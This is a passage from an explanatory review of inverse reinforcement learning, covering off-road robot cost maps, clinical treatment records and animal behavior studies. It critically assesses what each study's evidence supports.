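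The Crusher team ran two such comparisons, driving the same course with different overhead maps. The team scored each run by the total cost of the terrain Crusher drove over, computed from its onboard sensor data.

| Course and overhead map | Distance | Average speed | Total cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, learned | 6.63 km | 2.59 m/s | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| First, hand-tuned | 6.49 km | 2.38 m/s | 14,385 | 264.5 |
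| Second, learned | 6.01 km | 2.32 m/s | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| Second, hand-tuned | 5.81 km | 2.23 m/s | 21,220 | 517.9 |
| Second, no map | 6.19 km | 1.65 m/s | 26,693 | 224.9 |

With the learned maps, Crusher drove slightly farther but over better ground, and its total cost was 23% lower on the first course and 15% lower on the second. These costs were computed with the onboard cost function, which was itself hand-tuned, so the measure did not obviously favor the learned maps. But Crusher drove each course only once with each map. If the sections between waypoints are treated as independent trials, the improvement in average cost is significant at the 5% level and the improvement in speed only at the 10% level.

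A timed test on two square kilometers compared LEARCH with the usual method, which was to train a classifier to sort the ground into a few classes and then set a cost for each class by hand. The usual method took an expert 60 minutes, while drawing example routes for LEARCH took 12. The error in reproducing an expert's withheld routes was 0.56 with the hand-set costs and 0.43 with LEARCH.

Silver and colleagues also used LEARCH to set the costs of the same classes, which gave an error of 0.52. Better costs therefore account for 0.04 of the improvement. The other 0.09 came from using all the image features instead of sorting the ground into classes first. IRL is partly responsible for that gain too, because a person would struggle to weight so many features by hand.

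### Replacing three years of tuning

Engineers had spent more than three years refining the cost function for Crusher's onboard sensors. They recorded 145 changes to its structure and over 300 to its parameters, which Silver and colleagues estimate took hundreds of hours. The replacement was learned from about 3 kilometers of driving by remote control, which took a few hours to collect.

Learning was harder here because Crusher discovers the terrain as it drives. If an operator heads straight for the goal, sees a dead end and turns back, the recorded path looks as if the operator planned the detour from the start. The algorithm therefore evaluated each moment using only what the sensors had detected by then, and could drop moments that didn't fit the rest of the drive. In one experiment, dropping about 10% of the moments slightly improved predictions on new drives.

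The researchers then compared four cost functions over more than 150 kilometers, with 295 trips between waypoints for each, and counted the emergency stops made for safety. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Cost function | Safety stops | Average speed | Changes of direction per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned | About 8 | 3.24 m/s | 10.7 |
| Learned with the long-range planner | About 16 | 3.34 m/s | 8.1 |
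| Learned with the short-range planner | About 10 | 3.28 m/s | 10.0 |
| Same, with adjusted demonstrations | About 9 | 3.39 m/s | 8.2 |

The cost function learned with the long-range planner caused twice as many stops as the hand-tuned one. The long-range planner does not account for how sharply the vehicle can turn, so a modest cost is enough to send it around an obstacle. But the short-range planner that steers Crusher chooses among a limited set of maneuvers, so the obstacle's cost has to be high enough to justify a hard swerve. The right cost for a rock therefore depends on both the rock and the planner, which is a practical reason not to treat learned costs as facts about the terrain.

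The last version first replaced the operator's path with the most similar maneuver that the short-range planner could make. With the cost function it learned, Crusher drove about 5% faster than with the hand-tuned one, backed up less, and drew less motor current. Silver and colleagues describe its safety as seemingly equal because the difference in stops was not significant. But with only eight or nine stops for each cost function, the true stop rate with the learned one could plausibly be anything from less than half to nearly three times the hand-tuned rate. The evidence supports a small gain in efficiency and a very large saving in labor, but it can't establish equal safety.

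The costs discussed so far described only the ground. *Learning Autonomous Driving Styles and Maneuvers from Expert Demonstration* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2012) added learned preferences about motion, such as how much to avoid sharp turns. It reported that learned preferences beat hand-tuned ones in simulation and on a real vehicle, with less work for the expert.

### Walking robots learn in simulation

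Legged robotics mostly adopted reinforcement learning in simulation instead of inverse reinforcement learning. In 2019, Hwangbo and colleagues at ETH Zurich used it to train controllers for ANYmal, a larger quadruped. With these controllers, the real robot ran faster than it had with earlier ones and could get up after a fall. In 2020, Lee and colleagues published a controller that crossed mud, snow and rubble without cameras. A 2022 version that also sensed the terrain ahead completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in about the time recommended for people.

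Engineers wrote the rewards for these controllers, mainly for moving at a commanded speed, with penalties for undesirable motions. The method is neither direct imitation of people nor preference learning, since nobody demonstrated a gait or compared two of them. (The 2020 controller did imitate another policy, but that policy had learned in simulation from a hand-written reward.)

Training in simulation removed the problem that Kolter and colleagues had used IRL to solve. A LittleDog planner chose footholds before trying them, so it needed a score for each one. A simulated robot can step on a bad foothold and fall thousands of times, so its policy learns to avoid such places from a reward that has no terms for slope or the shape of a support triangle. As in drone racing, the reward only has to measure success at the task.

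### Why off-road driving kept the cost map

Simulation solves less of the off-road problem. Silver and colleagues had already considered using it to estimate the probability that a vehicle would tip over or get stuck. Even an accurate estimate would not determine how much risk to accept for a shorter route, or whether the vehicle should stay out of sight. Those choices depend on the operator's preferences, which a demonstration can convey. A long-range vehicle also has to choose among routes over ground it hasn't reached, so its planner still needs a map of costs.

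Newer systems replace hand-designed terrain features with neural networks. In 2023, Triest and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon used IRL to train networks that estimate terrain costs from sensor data, and how uncertain those costs are. An operator can make the vehicle more or less cautious about uncertain ground such as tall grass. In field tests, the vehicle needed 57% fewer interventions than with a baseline that judged terrain by its geometry. The baseline could not use everything the network had learned about the appearance of terrain, so part of the gain may come from better perception. Crusher faced a harder test, against a cost function that engineers had refined for three years, and IRL's main advantage there was saving time.

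## Reading doctors' priorities from treatment records

Researchers who apply IRL to medicine usually want the reward itself, because they hope to learn what doctors are trying to achieve. In off-road navigation, by contrast, a learned terrain cost is good enough if the vehicle gets across the field. In these medical studies, a state is a summary of a patient's condition, such as recent vital signs and test results, and an action is a treatment decision, such as a drug dose for the next four hours. The researchers fit a reward to hospital records and interpret its weights as the doctors' priorities.

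*Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (2019) illustrates the appeal with sepsis, in which an infection leads to life-threatening organ failure. Clinicians often give these patients vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but it is hard to get them to list everything they consider when choosing a dose. An inferred reward might supply that list and show whether it matches clinicians' stated goals.

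A reward that accurately describes how doctors treat patients may not be suitable for recommending treatment. If the doctors in one hospital give too much fluid, a reward that explains their choices could help an administrator compare them with doctors elsewhere. But a program that optimized the same reward would recommend too much fluid.

### Ventilators and sedatives in intensive care

Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, studied when doctors take patients off a ventilator and how much sedative they give in the meantime. They selected 707 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital. The patients were all adults who received the sedative propofol, spent at least 24 hours on a ventilator and left the hospital alive.

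The state consists of 13 items, including heart rate, blood oxygen, age and whether the patient is on the ventilator. The group filled the gaps between readings to get a complete state every ten minutes. The eight actions combine ventilator on or off with four levels of sedation. The reward has seven parts based on a hospital's guidelines, such as keeping vital signs within a safe range and avoiding sudden changes in them, so IRL only had to find seven weights.

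Abbeel and Ng's algorithm did not converge on these data. Yu and colleagues attribute this to features tied to the length of a patient's stay and the number of times doctors inserted a breathing tube. These depend partly on ward shortages and doctors' personal preferences, so they do not reliably distinguish expert care from other care. Yu and colleagues switched to Bayesian IRL, which applies the usual choice rule to one decision at a time. They estimated each decision's long-term reward from the recorded changes in patients' conditions.

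They judged the result by how often the learned policy made the same decision as the doctors in 141 withheld admissions.

| Reward weights | Both decisions | Ventilator | Sedative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred by IRL | 53.9% | 99.7% | 54.2% |
| All equal | 53.5% | 99.6% | 53.9% |
| Random (three sets) | 14.1–23.5% | 34.9–45.7% | 39.1–54.1% |

IRL improved on equal weights by only 0.4 percentage points. The 99.7% for ventilation is also less impressive than it looks. If a patient comes off the ventilator after three days, only one of the 432 ten-minute decisions is a change, so a model that always predicts no change would be right 99.8% of the time. The study doesn't compare either figure with a direct imitation baseline.

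The largest inferred weights are 0.26 for keeping vital signs in range and 0.28 for time on the ventilator. If all the weights were equal, each would be 0.14. Yu and colleagues conclude that doctors give these two goals priority. But equal weights reproduced almost as many decisions, so the records provide little evidence for the inferred weights over equal ones. The ventilator goal is also ambiguous. The paper describes it as a penalty for each additional hour on the ventilator, but the published formula adds it as a reward, which would mean that doctors like to keep patients on ventilators.

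Yu and colleagues also report that doctors pay more attention to heart rate and breathing rate than to oxygen levels. They base this on which measurements most influenced the learned policy. But the policy with equal weights relied on much the same measurements, so the pattern is not evidence that IRL discovered what doctors prioritize.

### Sepsis

Yu, Ren and Liu (2019), in *Deep inverse reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment*, used a small decision tree to find the measurements that matter most for predicting death, then used IRL to set their weights in the reward. The tree selected blood oxygen pressure and clotting time, and Yu and colleagues recommend paying more attention to both when designing treatments. Because the tree selected these measurements by how well they predict death, their selection isn't evidence that doctors were trying to improve them.

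A later version of the model used hourly records of 14,012 patients from MIMIC-III, with 30 measurements in each state. The 25 actions combined five doses of intravenous fluid with five doses of vasopressor. The reward used the two measurements from the tree, along with changes in blood pressure, lactate and standard severity scores. The resulting policies generally recommended about 40% less fluid and 35% less vasopressor than the doctors gave. The best policy had a lower estimated mortality, but the estimate came from patients whose doctors had not followed its advice. By this point the model was being used to recommend treatment rather than to describe what doctors did.

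### Rewarding the predicted effects of treatment

Mihaela van der Schaar's group at the University of Cambridge has mostly used these methods to describe how doctors treat patients. *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Bica, Hüyük and colleagues, 2020) keeps the usual weighted sum as the reward, but the features in that sum are predictions of the patient's measurements after each possible treatment. A separate model makes these predictions from the patient's whole history. It is designed to correct for how doctors chose past treatments, since otherwise a drug that doctors give to the sickest patients would appear to make people sick.

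Suppose a cancer patient's tumor and side effects are each rated on a scale from 0 to 1. Treatment would probably leave them at 0.4 and 0.6, while waiting would leave them at 0.6 and 0.3. With weights of −0.7 on the tumor and −0.3 on side effects, treatment scores −0.46 and waiting −0.51, so the doctor treats. If the weights are swapped, treatment scores −0.54 and waiting −0.39, so the doctor waits. The weights show how aggressively a doctor treats. In a simulation with known weights, Bica and colleagues recovered them more accurately than the older methods.

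They then applied the method to 6,631 intensive care patients who had received antibiotics. It matched 83.4% of the doctors' decisions, compared with 70.1% to 77.5% for four other IRL methods. They did not compare it with direct imitation.

Temperature had the largest weight, followed by white blood cell count. Bica and colleagues point out that this agrees with medical guidelines, because both are warning signs of sepsis. But a doctor who prescribes antibiotics for a feverish patient is trying to cure an infection, and the fever is mainly a sign of it. The weight on temperature is useful for predicting prescriptions, but it doesn't represent the doctor's goal.

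### Facts missing from the record

Bica and colleagues assume that the record includes every variable that affects both the treatment and its outcome. But doctors can see a patient's skin color, hear confused speech or talk to the family, and much of what they learn may never be recorded. Without this information, a sensible doctor can appear to want something absurd.

Suppose 200 patients look identical in the record, but the doctor can see at the bedside that 150 of them are severely ill. A drug would raise those patients' chance of survival from 40% to 60%. The other 50 have a 96% chance of survival without the drug, and its side effects would lower that chance. The doctor cares only about survival, and therefore gives the drug only to the 150 severely ill patients.

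In the record, 60% of treated patients survive and 96% of untreated ones do, so the drug appears to reduce survival by 36 percentage points. The doctor nevertheless gives it to 75% of these seemingly identical patients. If the reward is w times the chance of survival, the usual choice rule gives

0.75 = exp(0.60w) / (exp(0.60w) + exp(0.96w))

The solution is w = −3.05, which means that the doctor prefers patients to die. Adding a column for severe illness to the record would make w positive. This error is obvious, but a smaller one, such as too low a weight on side effects, could easily be mistaken for a finding.

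*Deconfounding Reinforcement Learning in Observational Settings* (2018) gives a real case of the same problem, in which the size of a kidney stone affects both the choice of treatment and the chance of recovery. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a driver who reacts to how hard the car in front is braking. The data omit that braking, and the policy IRL produces earns only half the driver's reward.

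Direct imitation has the same weakness. An imitator trained on the 200 patients can learn to give the drug 75% of the time but can't identify which patients need it. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats facts that the expert sees but the log omits as a general problem for imitation. These omissions lead to poor prescriptions with either method, but IRL also produces a false statement about what the doctor wants.

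A patient's history can make up for some of the missing information. In the antibiotics study, adding the history to the latest measurements raised one older method's accuracy from 70.1% to 77.5%. But history can't help with facts that left no trace in the record. Researchers are still working on how to measure the harm missing information does, for example in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

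### Explaining decisions without a reward

Doctors can also be mistaken about the facts they do have. *Explaining by Imitating* (Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues, 2023) simulated a doctor who declares a patient healthy once 90% sure, but who overestimates how reliably the test detects disease. After two negative results, the doctor is sure enough to stop. A method that assumed the doctor knew the test's true accuracy estimated the threshold at about 70%, so the doctor's overconfidence in the test appeared as a willingness to decide with less certainty.

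INTERPOLE, a method developed by Hüyük and colleagues, estimates how a doctor's beliefs about a patient change with each test result and the beliefs at which the doctor tends to take each action. It does not infer a reward or assume that doctors behave optimally. The researchers argue that a reward is too general to explain a single decision, while a sentence such as "the doctor orders a scan when fairly sure of mild impairment" explains it directly.

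The researchers tested the method on the records of 1,737 people in a long-running Alzheimer's study, who came for visits every six months. Each person could be functioning normally or have mild cognitive impairment or dementia, and at each visit doctors decided whether to order an MRI scan. Theirs is one of the few clinical studies to compare IRL with direct imitation. In the table, an area under the curve of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a lower Brier score means more accurate probabilities.

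| Method | Area under the curve | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| INTERPOLE | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| IRL with a learned model of the disease | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| IRL designed for offline data | 0.54 | 0.24 |

Both IRL methods did worse than behavioral cloning, and one was barely better than guessing. The exact gaps are uncertain because the published margins of error are up to 0.07 on the area under the curve. None of the methods predicted scans well.

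INTERPOLE suggested that 6.5% of the patients were diagnosed late and that 19% of the scans may have been unnecessary. These figures are a starting point for reviewing cases, because a scan that looks unnecessary may have had a reason that isn't in the record. Hüyük and colleagues showed the learned policies to nine clinicians in four countries, and seven preferred the description in terms of beliefs to a reward function. The survey was small, but it is evidence against the idea that doctors will find reward functions easy to interpret.

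### Liver allocation and known changes in the rules

Hospital rules can distort IRL's results, much as missing symptoms can. If a patient spends an extra night on a ventilator because no bed is free elsewhere, the record makes the doctor look cautious about removing the breathing tube. But an official checking whether doctors follow a rule needs to see that rule's effect.

*Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2021) used this idea to study how the allocation of donated livers in the United States changed between 1995 and 2020. For each liver, the data show which patients were on the waiting list and which one received it. Eight features describe each match, including age, weight difference and blood tests. Like other IRL methods, the method gives each feature a weight, but it lets the weights change gradually over the years.

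This problem requires no patient simulator, because giving a liver to one person hardly affects which organs arrive next. Each choice can therefore be treated separately, which is what "bandits" refers to.

Creatinine (a measure of kidney function) and INR (a measure of blood clotting) were among the least important features in 2000. Both became much more important over the next few years, less important toward the end of the decade, and more important again after 2015. This fits the history of the MELD score, which ranks patients by the severity of their liver disease and relies heavily on these two tests. Officials introduced the score in 2002, doctors later made growing use of exceptions to it, and officials capped the exceptions in 2015. The method had no information about these dates.

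Few clinical IRL studies have such a good external check. The result for bilirubin fit less neatly, since it is also part of the score but gained no importance until 2008. Hüyük and colleagues suggest that bilirubin has a smaller role in the score and mattered more once patients were generally sicker. The method also can't separate what transplant doctors value from what the rules require, and the researchers explicitly do not claim to identify anyone's "real intentions."

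Letting the weights drift worked better than cutting the records into separate periods. In tests with simulated doctors, running ordinary IRL on each of five or ten periods gave larger errors than ignoring the changes, because each period had too little data.

### Estimating what a new treatment policy would do

A developer who wants to recommend treatments has to show that the new policy would help patients. Lu, Shahn and colleagues note in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* that a game policy can be tested by playing the game, but trying a treatment policy on patients could be unsafe. *medR* (2026) likewise describes clinical reinforcement learning as strictly offline, with rare and delayed outcomes.

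Offline evaluation gives extra weight to the outcomes of patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy recommends. The number of such patients falls quickly as the number of decisions grows. If a policy agrees with doctors on 80% of decisions, independently each time, and doctors make a decision every four hours for three days, only 1.8% of patients would have received the recommended treatment at all 18 decisions. The estimate for the policy would then depend on those few patients, who may be unusual in ways that the record doesn't capture.

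*Smart Imitator* (Perera, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies inverse reinforcement learning to data from 12,305 sepsis patients. To allow for doctors' mistakes, it first uses a clinical rule to pick out bad decisions, such as those after which a patient did worse than similar patients. It then builds good, mixed and bad policies from the sorted data and learns a reward that ranks them in that order. Much of the reward therefore comes from the rule, and less from what doctors seem to pursue.

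| Policy | Estimated mortality | Estimated reward | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21.4% | 9.40 | 37,915 |
| Three imitation-based methods | 17.3–18.6% | 0.83–7.44 | 91–545 |
| Reinforcement learning, hand-written reward | 14.8% | 3.47 | 1,266 |
| Smart Imitator | 11.9% | 20.40 | 860 |

Smart Imitator's effective sample size, meaning the amount of data that bears on its policy, is about 2% of the doctors', so the published margin of ±0.01 percentage points on its estimated mortality is far too narrow. The two other measures also conflict. Reinforcement learning with a hand-written reward has a much lower estimated reward than the doctors, which implies that it would harm patients, but also a much lower estimated mortality, which implies that it would save them. Perera and colleagues found a similar advantage for their method in diabetes, where it cut the estimated share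 of patients with high blood sugar from 73.6% to 58.2%, again based only on recorded data.

In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care* (2024), Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues account for imperfect doctors by running IRL once, removing the treatment histories that depart furthest from the consensus, and running it again. The benefits of removing suboptimal decisions varied by disease and demographic group. The method can find errors that other doctors would recognize, but it may also discard histories in which a doctor broke with the consensus for a good reason that nobody recorded.

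### Recent work and use with patients

Yu, Bica, Hüyük, Bovenzi, Perera and their co-workers all relied on stored records, and some also used simulations. None reported a prospective trial or use at the bedside. The evidence for IRL in medicine is therefore entirely offline, and it is stronger for describing some kinds of decision than for improving treatment.

Recent papers question the assumption that one fixed reward explains a doctor's decisions. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* notes that clinical IRL needs near-optimal doctors, a coherent reward and enough examples of expert decisions. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) argues that clinicians' intent changes as a patient's condition develops, so a single case may involve several strategies. It also observes that when experts and non-experts make the same decision, that decision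 can't help distinguish between the two groups, however much it affects the patient.

Other researchers look for information about goals outside the treatment record. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses written clinical notes, and *medR* uses language models to help design the reward. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes learning from cases where clinicians override an AI system's recommendation. Unlike an ordinary treatment record, an override shows the option the clinician rejected as well as the one they chose. But the clinician may have acted on information the system didn't have, so the system would also need to record the reason for the override.

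## Explaining animal and human behavior in science

The reward that IRL infers from an animal's behavior is a hypothesis that biologists can test by starving the animal, moving its water or removing some of its neurons and watching what changes. Hospital records don't allow a similar test because they can't show what a doctor would have done for a different patient. For example, a mouse might turn left at a junction because it wants the water there, or it might do so out of habit. Recordings of those turns can't distinguish between the two explanations, but if someone moves the water to the right, a mouse that wants the water should turn right, while one acting out of habit will keep turning left.

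The easiest ways to test an inferred reward are to check whether it predicts held-out behavior and whether it outperforms a simpler model, but these tests can't distinguish between rewards that imply the same behavior. Researchers can tell such rewards apart by changing the animal or its surroundings, and brain recordings provide evidence beyond the behavior itself.

### Worms that seek a temperature

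The roundworm *C. elegans* associates temperature with food. On a surface with a temperature gradient, worms raised at 20°C with plenty of food move toward 20°C, while worms kept at 20°C without food move away from it. A worm can't see the gradient or its own position on it, and several control rules would get it to the right place. *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* (Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues, 2018) used IRL to find out which rule the worm follows.

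They put 80 to 150 worms at a time on plates with gradients of 14–20, 17–23 or 20–26°C and tracked them for an hour. The state had two parts, the temperature at the worm's position and how fast that temperature was changing. A moving worm can't turn instantly, so the model starts from where momentum would take it:

P(next state) ∝ P(next state from momentum alone) × exp(value of next state)

The value of a state is the total reward the worm can expect from there on, minus the effort of steering. Suppose momentum alone is equally likely to carry a worm to a warmer or a colder state, and the warmer state has a value 1 higher. The worm then goes to the warmer state 73% of the time. If momentum alone would carry the worm to the colder state 80% of the time, a worm with the same preference goes to the warmer state only 40% of the time. Fitting a model that ignored momentum would wrongly suggest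 that this worm prefers the cold.

For fed worms, the inferred value was highest at a steady 20°C. They favored warming below 20°C and cooling above it, and they also tended to move along lines of constant temperature. Starved worms avoided 20°C based only on the temperature, not on how fast it was changing.

Yamaguchi and colleagues checked the result for fed worms in several ways. Temperature and its rate of change together predicted withheld movements significantly better than temperature alone (p = 0.0002). Both patterns were stronger in the real data than in 1,000 shuffled versions (p < 0.001). They also removed particular types of neuron. Worms without AWC neurons behaved normally, but worms without AFD neurons headed for the cold, and their inferred value no longer depended on the rate of change.

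The researchers already knew that AFD neurons respond to changes in temperature, so they included the rate of change in the state. The experiment therefore supports an existing idea about these neurons. It is weaker evidence that IRL was needed, because the study didn't test a model that predicts movement directly from the same two measurements.

### Mice whose goals change

Most IRL methods assume one fixed reward, but what an animal wants can change, for example after it drinks. In *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022) let the reward change over time. They used recordings of mice moving freely for seven hours in a dark labyrinth with 127 junctions and end points. Ten mice were thirsty and could find water at one end point. Another ten were not thirsty and had no water in the labyrinth.

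The model combines a few maps, each of which gives every location a reward:

reward at time t = w₁(t) × map₁ + w₂(t) × map₂

The algorithm learns both the maps and the weights, and a penalty on sudden changes makes the weights vary gradually. For the thirsty mice, one map rewarded the water port and the other rewarded the entrance, which the researchers called home. The port had the higher reward at the start of a trip, and home overtook it after about six seconds. For the other mice, a map that rewarded much of the labyrinth replaced the water map, and the location of the missing port had no higher reward than the average location.

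The model predicted withheld trips much better than two IRL methods with a fixed reward. Those methods are easy baselines to beat, and the study did not compare the model with one that has no reward function but lets choice probabilities change over time.

Ashwood and colleagues attribute the switch from water to home to satiation and fatigue, but six seconds is a short time for fatigue to develop. The port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that had just drunk gained nothing by staying and may have left without wanting water any less. The model could not represent this explanation because its state did not include whether the port was empty.

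Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, addressed part of this problem by letting the reward depend on the mouse's previous location as well as its current one. In their model, the mouse switches between separate rewards, and the probability of a switch depends on where it is. They used 238 recordings of 500 steps each from the thirsty mice. The earlier study had selected groups of similar trips about 20 steps long. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) criticizes this selection because it could distort the natural statistics of behavior.

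The model found three rewards, for water, home and exploration. For an exploring mouse already at the port, leaving was worth 1.0 and staying 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. This fits the 90-second rule, although the researchers had not given the model the rule or the port's location. Including the mouse's previous location improved predictions of behavior not used to fit the model.

The number of goals and their names are less certain. Ke and colleagues kept three rewards because adding a fourth mainly split exploration into two similar ones. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) fitted two rewards to the thirsty mice's behavior and labeled these rewards "thirsty" and "tired." But a mouse that returns to the entrance and stays there could be tired or could feel safer there.

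Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, replaced the fixed window of past locations with a small neural network that summarizes everything the mouse has done so far. The model again identified water, home and exploration as the mice's goals. The log-likelihood on withheld data rose from −0.73 with Ke's method to −0.65. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability assigned to each recorded move rose from 48% to 52%. The agreement between methods is reassuring, but it all comes from the same ten thirsty mice.

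### Looking for the reward in the brain

Ke and colleagues also studied mice wandering in an empty arena while a sensor recorded dopamine, a chemical signal involved in reward, in one region of the brain. Software had divided the mice's movements into short units such as grooming, sniffing and running. The current unit served as the state and the next unit as the action.

The best model had five rewards, whose correlations with average dopamine levels were 0.40, 0.04, 0.18, 0.48 and 0.27. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found a correlation of about 0.3 on the same data with a different method. These models inferred rewards from behavior alone, so any agreement with dopamine is independent evidence, which few other uses of IRL have. This evidence is modest, since even a correlation of 0.48 accounts for only 23% of the variation. It is also unclear how strong the correlation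 should be. Many neuroscientists think dopamine signals the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it got, so even the true reward might correlate poorly with dopamine.

Ke and colleagues also used the arena data to compare IRL with direct imitation. A standard model of animal behavior predicts each unit of behavior from the previous one, which they explain is equivalent to their own model with behavioral cloning in place of IRL. All the IRL versions predicted withheld behavior better than this standard model. Both kinds of model can describe the same behavior, because the 81 entries in the reward table are enough to reproduce any set of choice probabilities. The advantage of IRL therefore presumably comes from how the models learn from limited data.

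Unlike in the labyrinth, adding the previous state made predictions worse. Ke and colleagues suspect this happened because they had merged repeated units, which left uneven amounts of time between steps.

### Where people look when searching

Psychologists have applied the same methods to eye movements. Zelinsky, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Goal-directed Attention Control Using Inverse-Reinforcement Learning*, recorded people searching photographs for a microwave or a clock. Their model learned, for instance, that people look along walls for clocks. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Goal-directed Human Attention Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended this to 18 kinds of target. Ten students each searched 6,202 images, and the model used about 100,000 fixations (the points where the eyes pause) from the images that contained the target.

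The state represents what a viewer could know so far. It starts as a set of maps, made from a blurred version of the image, that show where 134 kinds of object and background seem to be. Each fixation replaces part of these maps with a sharp version. The action is the next place to look.

The table shows how quickly the gaze reached the target, how direct its path was, and how closely the sequence of fixations matched a person's. Higher scores are better.

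| Source of eye movements | Speed | Directness | Similarity to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.20 | 0.86 | 0.490 |
| IRL | 4.51 | 0.83 | 0.422 |
| Object detector | 4.05 | 0.69 | 0.414 |
| Behavioral cloning | 3.89 | 0.71 | 0.409 |
| A person's path from another image | 0.80 | – | 0.295 |

IRL and behavioral cloning used the same state and policy network, so this is a fair comparison of the two learning methods. IRL did better on every measure and needed fewer training images. But its lead in similarity was small, and a detector that looked wherever the target seemed likely to be did almost as well.

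Yang and colleagues also interpret the learned reward. When people search for a computer mouse, the reward is high around the laptop, and when they search for a television, it is high around the monitor. But the method is the adversarial imitation that Bhattacharyya and colleagues used for highway driving. The reward is the logarithm of

D = human frequency / (human frequency + model frequency)

If people look at the laptop 30% of the time and the model does so 10% of the time, D is 0.75 and the reward is −0.29. Once the model also looks there 30% of the time, D is 0.5 and the reward is −0.69, the same as everywhere else. A perfectly trained model would therefore have a flat reward map. The published maps show where training was still pushing the model to look more often, rather than what people find rewarding.

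Another analysis gives better evidence that context matters. The researchers removed one kind of object at a time from the model's state and measured how well the model searched without it. Information about a cake helped the model find a knife, while information about a fork made the search worse. The equivalent test on people would be to edit the cake out of the photograph.

### Filling gaps in seabird tracks

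Ecologists can use IRL without knowing why an animal goes where it does. *Can AI predict animal movements?* (Hirakawa, Yamashita and colleagues, 2018) used it to fill gaps in the recorded tracks of shearwaters, a type of seabird. Filling a gap is like the taxi study's test of predicting a whole route from its start and end. If a bird's track stops on one side of a peninsula and resumes on the other, a straight line between the two points would cross land. A reward learned from complete tracks can favor a path around the coast if shearwaters usually avoid land.

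This use is easy to check, because a researcher can delete part of a complete track and see how well the model restores it. For this purpose, the reason the birds avoid land hardly matters. According to Ke and colleagues, the study also found that males and females prefer different migration routes. That is harder to establish, because birds with the same preferences would also take different routes if they had learned about different feeding areas.

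*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Collective Animal Movement* (2020) applies the kind of model used for the worms to animals that move in groups. The model separates how an animal would move passively from the penalty it is willing to accept to move differently.

### Mistaken beliefs that look like preferences

The main objection to these explanations is that IRL requires an assumption about what the animal knows and how it plans. If that assumption is wrong, the inferred reward can fit the behavior and still be wrong. The worms without AFD neurons are a possible example. Their inferred value rises as the temperature falls, as if they liked the cold. But the researchers had removed neurons that sense temperature, so the worms may have wanted the same temperature as before and been unable to tell whether they were getting closer to it.

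Limited planning has a similar effect. A mouse that thinks only two turns ahead will ignore water three turns away, and a model that assumes long-range planning will infer that the mouse isn't thirsty. Ke and colleagues tested one version of this problem in the arena data by lowering the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.7. A reward ten steps away keeps 60% of its value at 0.95 and only 3% at 0.7, but the results were very similar.

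*Inverse Rational Control* (2018) proposes inferring an animal's rewards together with its assumptions about the world, which may be false. It treats the animal as acting sensibly given those assumptions. IRL usually takes the assumptions as known and infers only the reward, while some related methods do the reverse.

*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Daptardar and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to a task from animal experiments in virtual reality. A target called a firefly blinks briefly somewhere on the ground, and the animal has to steer to where it was. Only the moving texture of the ground shows how far the animal has gone. The method works as follows:

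1. Researchers define a family of possible animals, which differ in how they think their controls work, how noisy their senses are and how costly they find effort.
2. A program finds the best way for each of them to act, given its beliefs.
3. For each possible animal, the program works out what it would believe about its position at every moment of a recorded trial.
4. It then picks the animal whose beliefs and costs make the recorded actions most probable.

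The 2019 version of the paper tested the method on simulated agents and recovered the beliefs that the researchers had given them. This shows that the calculation works when the agent belongs to the assumed family, but a real animal may not belong to it.

Observed choices can't determine both beliefs and rewards if neither is restricted. In the labyrinth, with 127 locations and four actions, the choice probabilities contain 381 independent numbers, while Rawat and Rust count 64,898 in unrestricted rewards and beliefs. Inverse rational control avoids this problem by describing beliefs with a few parameters, but the choice of parameters is then another assumption to test.

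### Separating beliefs from rewards by experiment

Suppose an animal heads for a firefly 10 meters away but always stops after 8. It may overestimate its speed by 25%, so that 8 meters feels like 10, or it may know where it is and stop early to save effort. An IRL method that assumes accurate beliefs can only produce the second explanation, and it will find an effort penalty that fits the behavior perfectly. Experimenters can often distinguish the two explanations by varying the task.

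Testing a second distance distinguishes the animal that misjudges its speed from the one that saves effort. When the firefly is 4 meters away, the animal that misjudges its speed stops at 3.2 meters. If the penalty for effort is the same for every meter, and the penalty for missing grows with the square of the error, the effort-saving animal always stops 2 meters short, which here means at 2 meters.

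But if the cost of effort also grows with the square of the distance, the effort-saving animal covers 80% of any distance and also stops at 3.2 meters. Researchers would then need another experiment, such as doubling the payoff for accuracy. With the firefly at 10 meters, the effort-saving animal would go 8.9 meters, while the other would still stop at 8. The right experiments therefore depend on which alternative explanations a researcher takes seriously.

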